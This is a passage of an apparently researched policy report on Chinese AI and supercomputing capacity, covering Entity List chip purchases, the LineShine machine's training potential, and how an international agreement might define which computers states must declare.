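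The company says the system will serve research institutes, universities, businesses and individuals. Wang and Ma (2026) report in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that by October engineers had adapted more than 300 programs to the system, and over 20 of these had run on the full machine. The ten projects Sugon presented that month included work on weather, crop breeding, energy exploration and commercial spaceflight. All of these examples come from the manufacturer, which would be unlikely to present military work at a public conference.

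Sugon 8000 is separate from Songshan, the much smaller machine at the listed Zhengzhou center. BIS wrote that center's entry in 2021, years before the core node existed, and public descriptions do not make clear whether the node belongs to the center. Sugon's own listing applies to goods going to the company. An American supplier would therefore need to know who owns the node, who is building it and who will use it.

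### Which site did the work?

Before the network pooled computing power, an acknowledgment of the Tianjin center in a paper showed which city the computation ran in, and often which machine. Customers of the network can buy computing power regardless of where it is, and since December 2025 software can choose the site for them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025) describes an AI agent that takes a request in ordinary language, splits it into tasks and schedules the computing for each. The customer may never learn which site produced the result.

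This weakens the distinction between listed and unlisted centers. A university could use a listed center without choosing it, and a listed institution could rent chips at an unlisted commercial site. The US licence policy of January 2026 relies on Chinese chip buyers to screen their remote users, but a provider that sells through a marketplace with a million users would probably have to trust the marketplace to identify them.

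The blurring is greatest for small jobs, which the network can spread across the country. A large simulation still has to run mostly in one place because its nodes exchange data constantly. A signal in optical fiber takes roughly 10 milliseconds to travel the about 2,000 kilometers between Zhengzhou and Hami, thousands of times longer than between nodes in one machine. Most large AI training runs have the same problem, although developers can reduce it with methods that exchange data less often.

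Chinese officials could probably trace many pooled jobs to a site, even when the customer could not. The network's operators presumably know where each job runs, since they have to pay the right provider. A separate national monitoring platform was connected to about 70 percent of the country's AI computing by August 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* describes another national scheme, which gives computing resources identification codes and collects live data about their use.

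## What chips they have and how much AI training these allow

Public records show CAEP and one of the listed supercomputing centers buying Nvidia chips, but only in small numbers. Most of the AI capacity that outsiders can count at the listed institutions is in computers with Chinese processors, especially LineShine in Shenzhen. LineShine's theoretical computing power is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. That would be enough to train a large language model in one to four months, but it is only about 1 percent or less of China's AI computing.

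### Foreign chips bought despite the listings

*China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, Wall Street Journal, 2023) is the most detailed review of CAEP's purchases, but it is almost four years old. It found at least a dozen purchases of American chips since 2020 in CAEP's procurement documents. CAEP bought them from resellers in China, mostly small companies. Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a broad field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

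One tender from November 2020 was for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Four of the Nvidia chips were V100s, data center chips with about an eighth of an H100's peak FP16 speed. Even if all 49 had been V100s, their combined peak speed would have equaled that of only about six H100s.

Most of the other chips were ordinary products that anyone in China could buy on Taobao, an online marketplace. Nvidia replied that no company can monitor where every PC ends up. Consumer chips can still be useful for science, and The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) points out that many gaming cards contain the same silicon as Nvidia's data-center products. One such card is the GTX 1080 Ti, which CAEP researchers used for a 2022 paper. But its peak speed is only about 11 trillion FP32 operations a second, so matching one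 H100's FP16 speed would take roughly 90 of them.

Lin and Strumpf also found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts thought at least seven of these were relevant to maintaining warheads, and six of the seven were about laser fusion. Unlike tenders, which show what CAEP wanted to buy, such papers show that its scientists had a chip and used it, though they may have owned it for years. Neither source gives the total number of chips, and CAEP presumably doesn't advertise purchases for its most secret computers.

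The same article mentions a 2017 paper in which researchers at CAEP's Beijing institute discussed Intel's role in Tianhe-2 and in the analysis of nuclear reactors. This shows that CAEP's scientists were interested in one of the two machines BIS had named in 2015, but the nuclear work they discussed was reactor analysis rather than warhead design.

The Jinan center's purchase is more recent and even smaller. Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service found the award notice, dated 17 June 2026, on a government procurement website. The center paid 148,500 yuan (about $21,000) for two kinds of Nvidia product: the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. They were for a team working on edge computing, which means running AI on or near the device that collects the data.

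The notice gives the quantity only as "one batch" and doesn't specify the version of the RTX 5090. The standard card needs a US licence for sale anywhere in China, but Nvidia also makes reduced versions for the Chinese market. The DGX Spark is on general sale in China. A dealer would need a licence to pass any of these goods on to a listed center, even if they entered China legally.

The price at least limits how much the center could have bought. At US launch prices of about $2,000 for the card and $4,000 for the desktop computer, the money would buy one desktop and eight cards, equivalent to three or four H100s at most. Chinese prices were probably higher.

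The supplier, Qiyuan Jiasu of Tianjin, closely resembles Sitonholy, a former Nvidia partner that BIS listed in April 2024. The two companies' websites describe them in identical words and list the same customers in the same order. This makes it plausible that Qiyuan Jiasu took over some of Sitonholy's business, but Radio Free Asia found no direct evidence that the same people control both.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is on the Entity List, does research on military aircraft and missiles. A university record of 21 October 2026 shows that its management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known local supplier (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The record doesn't confirm delivery or where the cards came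 from (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier*). The cards probably did arrive, because Chinese agencies must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner.

Renting gave the university far more computing for its money. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, at a total cost of 882,700 yuan. The school got the use of 16 chips for almost the price of buying two. It wanted them for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing AI model, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. At 35 percent of peak speed, the 16 chips could do about 10^23 operations over the seven months.

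Several other universities also appear in the 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 that Baptista reviewed. The table compares the outright purchases by peak FP16 speed.

| Buyer | Date of record | Nvidia chips | Price in yuan | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAEP | November 2020 | 49, including four V100s | Not reported | 6 at most |
| Jinan center | June 2026 | RTX 5090 and DGX Spark, number unknown | 148,500 | 3 to 4 at most |
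| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | Two H200s | 874,700 | 2 |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | Three H100s | 769,800 | 3 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 2026 | One H100 and four A100s | 699,000 | 2.3 |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | Four A800s | 489,000 | 1.3 |

Even with the upper limits, these purchases add up to fewer than 20 H100s, less than 0.2 percent of LineShine's capacity.

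Procurement records probably miss much larger purchases, however. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found restricted Nvidia chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts, where a search for small chip orders could easily miss them. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough for a few hundred high-end chips.

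*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought a total of about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Hardly any of these can appear in the public notices. Most presumably went to buyers that don't have to publish their purchases, such as private companies, but some could be at secret military sites.

### LineShine's processors

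LineShine has no graphics chips or other separate accelerators. Each of its 22,680 nodes has two 304-core LX2 processors. Dongarra does not know who makes the chip or what manufacturing process they use. Harold (2026) identifies the vendor as Huawei in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*.

The LX2 is useful for AI because every core contains a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies each number in one short row by each number in another. With rows of 16 numbers, the core loads only 32 numbers to do 256 multiplications. Linpack and AI training both consist largely of this kind of multiplication. The LX2's published speed implies that each core does 256 FP16 multiplications per clock cycle, each followed by an addition.

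LineShine scored 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, which Harold sees as a sign that the machine is weak at AI. The score is only 3.6 times its FP64 Linpack score of 2.198 exaflop/s, while the ratio for the leading American machines is about nine. Harold attributes the low ratio to a lack of dedicated low-precision hardware and concludes that US export controls have so far stopped China from building an AI supercomputer.

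The explanation doesn't fit Dongarra's description of the processor, because the matrix units handle FP16. The multiple is low mainly because the LX2 is only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, while El Capitan's chips are eight times as fast. LineShine's 7.92 exaflop/s is about 72 percent of its FP16 peak of 11 exaflop/s, so the matrix units performed well on this test. LineShine is less specialised for AI than its American rivals, but it is still a large AI machine.

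Harold's argument about electricity is stronger. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 11,000 H100s would therefore need about 15 megawatts, a little over a third of what LineShine draws. The difference would matter to a company paying for its own electricity, but probably much less to a government that wanted a computer without foreign chips.

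### How long a training run would take

An H100 peaks at about 1 petaflop/s in FP16, a thousandth of an exaflop/s. Dividing LineShine's 11 exaflop/s by this gives about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

LineShine's equivalent in H100s depends on the number format. Epoch AI converts chips using their 8-bit speed, and by that method LineShine would count as about 20,000 H100s, because the LX2 is four times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers as in FP16. The FP16 figure is a better guide to LineShine's value for training, which the 8-bit figure would exaggerate. Developers who train in 8 bits mostly use floating-point formats, which can represent both very large and very small numbers, and Dongarra lists only whole numbers for the LX2's 8-bit mode.

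The estimated length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the machine's useful speed. Useful speed is peak speed multiplied by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the program achieves. At 35 percent utilisation, LineShine would do 3.85 × 10^18 useful operations a second and finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days.

| Size of training run | At 35 percent utilisation | At 10 percent utilisation |
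|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 30 days | 105 days |
| 10^26 operations | 300 days | 2.9 years |

The higher rate is realistic for a well-run AI cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of about 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, assumes 40 percent for large commercial training runs. The lower rate allows for a machine with less mature software.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese language model at the end of 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed. LineShine, with the equivalent of 11,000 of these chips, could repeat the run in about 11 days if it used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, or in several weeks at a third of that efficiency.

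LineShine could produce a capable model for a government that wanted its own, but it could not by itself keep pace with the leading companies. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If that growth continued, the largest runs would more than triple in size during the 300 days LineShine would need for 10^26 operations.

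### Memory, network and software

LineShine's processors have fast memory, but not much of it. Each LX2 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, more than 30 times as much as NUDT's MT-3000 can from its main memory. To reach its FP16 peak, the LX2 needs to do about 60 operations on each byte it reads. An H100 needs to do almost 300, so LineShine's processors should wait for data from this memory less often than an H100 would.

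Memory capacity is a bigger problem. Dongarra gives two figures for the fast memory on each processor, 32 and 64 gigabytes, but his total for the whole machine matches the lower one. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the machine has to store the weight itself, its latest correction, a more precise master copy and two running averages. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore need 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill the fast memory of 50 LX2s or 20 H100s, not counting intermediate results. Each LX2 also has 256 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory, but programmers would have to move data between the two at the right moments.

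Splitting a model over more processors increases the traffic between them. A model with 100 billion weights would fit on 25 nodes, so the whole machine could hold about 900 copies, each processing different text. A step covering 10 million fragments of text would take 6 × 10^18 operations, or about 1.6 seconds at 35 percent utilisation. After each step, the copies would have to combine their corrections to the weights, which would require each node to exchange about 16 gigabytes.

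At the full speed of its network connection, 200 gigabytes a second, a node could do this in less than a tenth of a second. But Dongarra's figure for traffic between the two halves of the machine works out at only about a fifth of that speed per node. In the worst case, the exchange would take 0.4 seconds, and utilisation would fall from 35 percent to about 28 percent. A good program can avoid part of this delay by sending some corrections while it calculates others. This example leaves out the intermediate results that the program would also have to pass between the 25 nodes that share a copy.

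Software could reduce training speed more than either memory or the network. Nvidia and its customers have spent years tuning programs for its chips, while the LX2 is new. Dongarra reports that new routines for attention, the part of a language model that calculates which words bear on which others, ran 13.6 times as fast on average as the best earlier version, which means the earlier version left most of the available speed unused. The new routines achieved more than 40 percent utilisation of the matrix units on some tasks. A complete training program would achieve less, because it also has to load data, wait for other nodes and save its progress.

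LineShine has an FP64 peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, according to TOP500 (2026). It reached 80 percent of that on Linpack but less than 1 percent on HPCG, a test that reads scattered data and does little arithmetic on it. El Capitan also reaches less than 1 percent of its peak on HPCG, so the low score isn't specific to the Chinese design. AI training is much more like Linpack than HPCG.

A long training run also has to survive hardware failures. LineShine's Linpack calculation took about four and a half hours, and a 30-day training run would last 160 times as long. Some of LineShine's more than 45,000 processors would almost certainly fail in that time, and each failure could force the program to restart from its last saved state.

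### AI work on Sunway and LineShine

The best evidence that a Chinese supercomputer of this kind can train very large models is BaGuaLu, a training system for New Sunway. Ma, He and colleagues at Tsinghua University and other institutions described it in 2022. The system trained a model with 14.5 trillion weights on about 96,000 processors, at just over 1 exaflop/s in mixed precision. The processors are about four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, so this was roughly 19 percent of their combined FP16 peak. At that speed, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 116 days.

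These were tests of speed and size, and the team did not train the model to completion. The model was also less demanding than its number of weights suggests, because it was a mixture of experts, a design in which each fragment of text passes through only a small part of the network. The team calculated that the machine could train a model with 174 trillion weights, but nobody is known to have trained one that large to a useful standard.

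BaGuaLu is still a helpful guide to what LineShine could achieve. It reached 19 percent utilisation, about half that of a good commercial cluster, on older processors with much less memory bandwidth. LineShine should be able to match that with enough programming effort, and would then take about 55 days to perform 10^25 operations.

AI on LineShine has so far mostly served science. Dongarra describes 14 projects submitted for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, several of which used AI. In the largest climate project, an AI model of the atmosphere with a 1-kilometer grid combined 10,240 parallel simulations with observations and produced a 30-day forecast, all within two hours. AI also replaced some of the atmosphere and ocean physics calculations in the project's conventional simulation, which cut the computation needed by 62 percent.

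A drug-discovery project screened 10 trillion possible compounds in 22.6 hours. An AI model proposed compounds that chemists should be able to make, and slower physical simulations checked samples of its choices. Another team trained models with billions of weights to predict the forces between atoms. This is the same kind of work as Deep Potential, the method that a CAEP researcher helped develop, but on a far larger scale. It is also the clearest example of LineShine being used to train a big model rather than run an existing one.

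None of the projects Dongarra describes is a general language model, and none seems to have come close to 10^25 operations. The drug project used about 90 percent of the machine for almost a day. Even if it had done only AI work, at 35 percent utilisation, it would have performed less than 3 percent of 10^25 operations. A run of that size would take up the entire machine for a month or more, and the center would have to turn away its weather forecasters and engineers while it ran. The center could do this if the government asked, but it would be a far bigger commitment than any of the published projects.

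### LineShine and China's total AI computing

The Chinese government's figure for the country's total AI computing had reached 1,882 exaflop/s by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, specifies that this is FP16 performance. It is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the figure was 2,185 exaflop/s by the end of June, almost three times as much as a year before. LineShine's 11 exaflop/s would be about 0.5 percent of the June total.

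The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the March figure with the Chinese machines in the TOP500 and raises the possibility of a "dark pool" of unreported computing. The gap does not show that China has hidden thousands of supercomputers, because the comparison mixes FP16 with FP64 and most AI clusters never enter the TOP500. The comparison is also out of date, since LineShine's appearance in June brought the ratio below 1,000.

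Independent estimates are surprisingly close to the official total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. The total is somewhat less than 2 million with the 660,000 that Epoch thinks were smuggled in. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected.

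Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, arrived at a higher figure, 2.8 million, by adding up four sources:

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that China bought legally from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Computing that Chinese customers rent abroad | 1,026,000 |

Without the rented computing, his total for chips inside China is about 1.8 million. This total is not fully independent of Epoch's, because he used Epoch's data for many of the legal and Chinese-made chips. His overall range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

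Nick Corvino also reached 2.8 million in a companion article for ChinaTalk, by estimating how much computing China's chatbots, businesses, video generators and training runs need. This agreement offers limited reassurance because Corvino had to assume that only 20 percent of China's AI chips are working at any moment. His answer would have been 1.9 million with 30 percent and 5.6 million with 10 percent.

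On these estimates, LineShine has about 0.4 to 1 percent of China's AI computing, depending on which total and number format are used. Most AI chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as in FP16, so the format makes little difference to their share. The LX2 is four times as fast, so LineShine's share doubles when measured with 8-bit numbers. These figures compare peak speeds, and a Chinese-made chip may fall further short of its peak in practice than an Nvidia chip does.

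### How much belongs to the state

No published estimate divides China's AI computing between the state and companies. Epoch puts all Chinese customers in one category. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides the nearest substitute, which is worldwide data. It found that companies' share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities owned about 15 percent in 2025, and the rest had mixed ownership.

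If China had the same split, its government and universities would own roughly 285,000 of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much as LineShine. There are good reasons to doubt that it does, because American machines make up about three-quarters of the worldwide data, and a few very large companies own most of the American total. The study also counts any company-owned machine as private, which would apparently include clusters belonging to China's state-owned telecoms companies. Sugon 8000 is hard to classify because its owner is unclear. Its 100,000 cards would equal about 17,000 H100s at Zakaria's average for the Chinese chipmaker Hygon.

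Public machines are probably overrepresented in the data, a bias in the opposite direction, because governments tend to publish more about their computers than companies do. The study recorded only about 110,000 H100-equivalents in China in March 2025. By the same 8-bit method, LineShine alone would have increased that figure by 18 percent, although it is a tiny part of the national total.

Counting only the chips the state owns also understates how many it can use. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s but rented 16 from Chinese companies, and those would count as private. Corvino instead estimates how computing is used. He allots about 45,000 H100-equivalents, 19 percent of the computing China needs to run finished models, to a category that includes government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems. He is less confident in this number than in any of his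 others, because military use of AI leaves almost no public trace.

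## Which computers a declaration would have to cover

A declaration regime could show how much of China's AI computing the state controls, but only if it required states to report the right machines. Negotiators could define which machines to declare by owner, type of chip, total capacity at a site, or use. For the institutions on the Entity List, a capacity threshold works best. It covers large machines regardless of who owns them or which chips they contain, and the small purchases it leaves out could not train a large model in any reasonable time.

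Five cases bring out the differences:

- LineShine, the machine at the Shenzhen center
- a small CAEP cluster, with the 49 Nvidia chips that the laboratory sought in November 2020
- Tianhe-3, which NUDT designed and many outside scientists use
- a commercial cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards, similar to Sugon 8000, that rents part of its capacity to state bodies
- the Jinan center's purchase of gaming cards and desktop AI computers in June 2026

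### By owner

An owner test would require every institution on a list to declare its computers, without anyone having to measure them. A test based on the Entity List would cover every case except the commercial cluster, which is probably the largest of the five. It would also cover Jinan's $21,000 purchase, even though that purchase hardly matters. An institution could avoid the test by renting chips or by founding a new company to own them.

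The Entity List is a poor template for deciding which computers to declare. The US government wrote it alone, and China would be unlikely to accept it as a definition of Chinese duties. It names organisations rather than machines, so a declaration based on NUDT's entry would not cover the Tianhe computers, which other bodies own. The rules that listed seven supercomputing centers also left out Kunshan, whose machine has a reported peak performance three times that of Tianhe-2A.

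It also leaves out much of the army's AI work. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. The vast majority of such companies, and of the research institutions in the data, are not under US sanctions.

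Some of the universities look civilian. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rates as a low security risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate. Beijing University of Technology won one contract, for prototype hardware to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate.

State-owned defence groups still won the largest contracts, averaging about $750,000, compared with $170,000 for companies without reported state ownership. McFaul and colleagues caution that public notices may not represent the army's AI buying as a whole. Their category covers drones and virtual reality as well as AI models, and the notices identify the sellers but not where any computing took place.

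The contracts with published values averaged about $256,000, enough to buy four H200s at the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid in October 2026. Many of these projects probably run on clusters too small for any workable declaration rule to cover, so a longer list of owners would not help much.

Some army purchases are larger. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, identifies dozens of notices over six months in which the army sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers based mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, and has won AI hardware contracts worth tens of millions of yuan from the army and other defence bodies. An army unit that buys such hardware may have no connection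 with NUDT, CAEP or a supercomputing center.

### By chip type

A chip test requires states to declare every chip above a set speed. US export controls already include a threshold of this kind, based on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by bit length. The strictest controls apply from 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

The result for LineShine's LX2 processor depends on the number format. The speeds below come from Dongarra, who gives the 8-bit figure for a node with two processors.

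| Format | Trillion operations a second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 64 | 3,859 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 32 | 3,859 |
| FP16 | 241.2 | 16 | 3,859 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 960 | 8 | 7,680 |

The LX2's speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length from FP64 down to FP16, so its score stays the same. From FP16 to 8 bits, its speed quadruples, which doubles the score. The US rule uses a chip's highest score, so on these figures the LX2's 8-bit score puts it over the limit. An agreement that measured chips in FP16, the more relevant format for training, would not cover it.

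The 8-bit figure is also the least certain. Dongarra's total for the whole machine implies a slightly lower speed per processor and a score of about 7,100, still over the limit. But *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes AI training on LineShine, gives the processor's speed only in FP64 and FP32. If the true 8-bit speed were only twice the FP16 speed, as on most AI chips, the LX2 would stay below the limit in every format.

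A rule written for graphics chips may miss the LX2 because it is a central processor (CPU). The notes to the US rule give examples of the chips it covers, including graphics processors, neural processors and accelerators. The examples are not exhaustive, but they don't include ordinary CPUs, so a company that makes or sells one might never calculate whether the rule covers it.

Someone calculating the LX2's score might count only its vector units, which many CPUs have, and leave out its matrix units. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on simulating charged particles with this processor, puts the matrix units' theoretical FP64 speed at about four times that of the vector units. The vector units alone would score only about 960.

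The United States has had to replace its measures of computer performance before. By 2006 officials had concluded that the existing formula could not keep up with computer design, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula treated systems built from cheap, widely sold processors much like specially ordered vector machines. Its replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited physics simulation but ignored the shorter formats AI now uses. BIS therefore introduced the present kind of score in 2022.

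The new rule applied only to chips that also had very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia worked around it by making the H800, which had slower links than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the definition in October 2023.

A bigger weakness of a per-chip limit is that it doesn't account for how many chips a machine contains. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the processor in New Sunway does 55.3 trillion FP16 operations a second, a speed that gives it a score of about 885. The machine has 102,400 of these processors, together equivalent to about 5,700 H100s. NUDT's MT-3000, the processor in Tianhe-3, scores about 740 on its FP64 speed. A per-chip limit would miss both machines, and any designer could avoid it by using many chips that fall below it.

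It would cover some other Chinese hardware. *Breaking the Training Barrier* also describes a second exascale computer, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, whose accelerators do 470 trillion FP16 operations a second and score 7,520. The cards in Sugon 8000, the commercial cluster, might fall on either side of the threshold. They would score about 2,700 if they matched the average for the chipmaker Hygon, but newer cards could be as fast as the second exascale computer's accelerators.

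Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips from the factory to looking for data centers, because few factories can make such chips and most data centers contain none. But Scher and Thiergart use the US criteria for what counts as an AI chip, so their approach would have the same problem with the LX2. Tracking the chips also requires knowing which factory makes them, which Dongarra could not establish for the LX2.

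### By total capacity at a site

The US definition of a supercomputer, quoted in KPMG (2022), is a capacity test, which adds up all the computing power at a site. Tianhe-2A exceeds the definition's FP64 threshold by less than 1 percent. The definition ignores FP16 performance, so it is better suited to simulation than to AI. An operator could also avoid meeting the definition by spreading the cabinets over more space than its volume limit allows.

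The most detailed test designed for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty would require states to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connect their machines, or if they work together on a job.

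The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training, which would require approval for runs above 10^22 operations and ban runs above 10^24. Sixteen H100s working in an 8-bit format at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. LineShine could reach the second in about three days at 35 percent of its FP16 peak.

Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others. Their definition relies on total capacity instead, and they give "every supercomputer" as an example of what it covers. It therefore doesn't matter whether the LX2 counts as an AI chip. LineShine crosses the threshold with 33 of its 22,680 nodes at FP16 speed, or with 17 at 8-bit speed. The memory limit is harder to apply because LineShine has no separate accelerators. If its fast memory counts, 21 nodes exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

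Based on published estimates of its FP64 speed, Tianhe-3 would count as about 5,000 to 6,500 H100s. The commercial cluster would count as at least 17,000. CAEP's 49 chips equal at most six H100s and Jinan's purchase three or four, so neither would have to be declared. Under the draft's assumptions, six H100s would need more than five years to reach 10^24 operations. CAEP may well have larger computers that outsiders don't know about, and those would have to be declared.

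Any threshold from six to about 5,000 H100-equivalents gives the same result for these five cases, but low thresholds are hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 H100s are fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A threshold of 1,000 would still cover the three large machines and would exempt many universities and companies.

If the threshold is high, a state could split its chips among sites to stay below it. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They think a government might accept a cost 30 percent higher than at a single site to avoid detection. The draft's rule on fast links helps against this, but inspectors would have to know about the links.

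A capacity test also covers computers that do no AI work. An agreement that counted every fast processor would include computers at weather services, at engineering companies and on some government networks, and the number of computers covered will grow as manufacturers build matrix units into ordinary server CPUs.

### By use

A use test would require states to declare only the computers on which they train AI. This would exempt weather services, and it would let a weapons laboratory leave its simulation computers undeclared.

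The two kinds of work are getting hard to tell apart. *Breaking the Training Barrier* describes training models of atomic forces on LineShine to speed up physics calculations, which the draft treaty would still count as training. The flame study ran a trained deep-learning network inside a simulation of burning fuel on New Sunway. A rule on training would not cover that job, because it didn't change the network's weights. Nor would the rule cover army tools that only run a finished DeepSeek model.

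The operator could cheat most easily, because it could describe a training run as something else and the job records might not show otherwise. In the commercial cluster, even the operator may not know what a state customer is doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats secret clusters and secret work on declared clusters as separate problems. Requiring states to declare only machines used for AI training would merge the two, because a machine whose owner reports no training would never appear in the declarations. A machine's capacity could instead determine whether a state must report it, since its use is more helpful for determining how closely inspectors look at it.

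### The five cases under each test

The owner column is based on the assumption that negotiators copied the Entity List. The chip column uses the US threshold of 4,800, and the capacity column uses the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Case | Owner | Chip type | Site capacity | Use for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Caught | Caught on the 8-bit figure, missed in FP16 | Caught: about 11,000 | Caught when it trains models |
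| Small CAEP cluster | Caught | Its V100s missed, at about 2,000 each | Missed: 6 at most | Missed if used only for fluid dynamics |
| Tianhe-3 | Caught if the Tianjin center owns it | Missed: about 740 | Caught: about 5,000 to 6,500 | Caught only if a customer trains models and the center reports it |
| 100,000-card commercial cluster | Missed unless its owner is listed | Depends on the card: about 2,700 to 7,500 | Caught: about 17,000 to 47,500 | Caught if the operator knows and reports the use |
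| Jinan purchase | Caught | Standard RTX 5090 caught; reduced version and DGX Spark missed | Missed: 3 to 4 at most | Probably missed, since the team mainly runs AI |

### Military computers in the draft agreements

International proposals to govern AI computing are still concepts or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and many assume monitoring technology that is not yet good enough. These proposals are therefore evidence of what specialists think an agreement would need, not of what governments would accept.

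The 2025 draft does not exempt armed forces or weapons laboratories, so a secret machine at Mianyang would have to be declared if it was large enough. Within 120 days, each state would have to submit a register giving the location of its covered clusters, the type and number of their chips, serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Each state would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

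After that, Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites where national security is at stake. In their notes, Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some large military and intelligence computers may have nothing to do with AI. They still want confirmation that nobody is using those machines for prohibited work. They also worry that states would see unequal checks as unfair, which seems likely if one side declared far more sensitive sites than the other.

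The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, but these concern the size of training runs, not the duty to declare a cluster. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the threshold of 16 H100s.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, would ban developing AI systems above a computing limit. A related policy paper suggested exempting a multinational group that would develop advanced AI. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, a posting of the treaty text, objected that if nobody knows how to build such AI safely, it makes no difference whether a company, an international body or the US military builds it.

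### Whether to exempt weapons simulation

The best argument for an exemption is that nuclear-weapon states might refuse to sign without one. Other states could infer what problems weapon designers are working on from how their computer is configured and how heavily it is used. India's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which leaves out military nuclear sites, is a precedent for such an exemption. Simulation also helps states maintain their warheads without explosive tests, and an agreement about AI should not make that harder.

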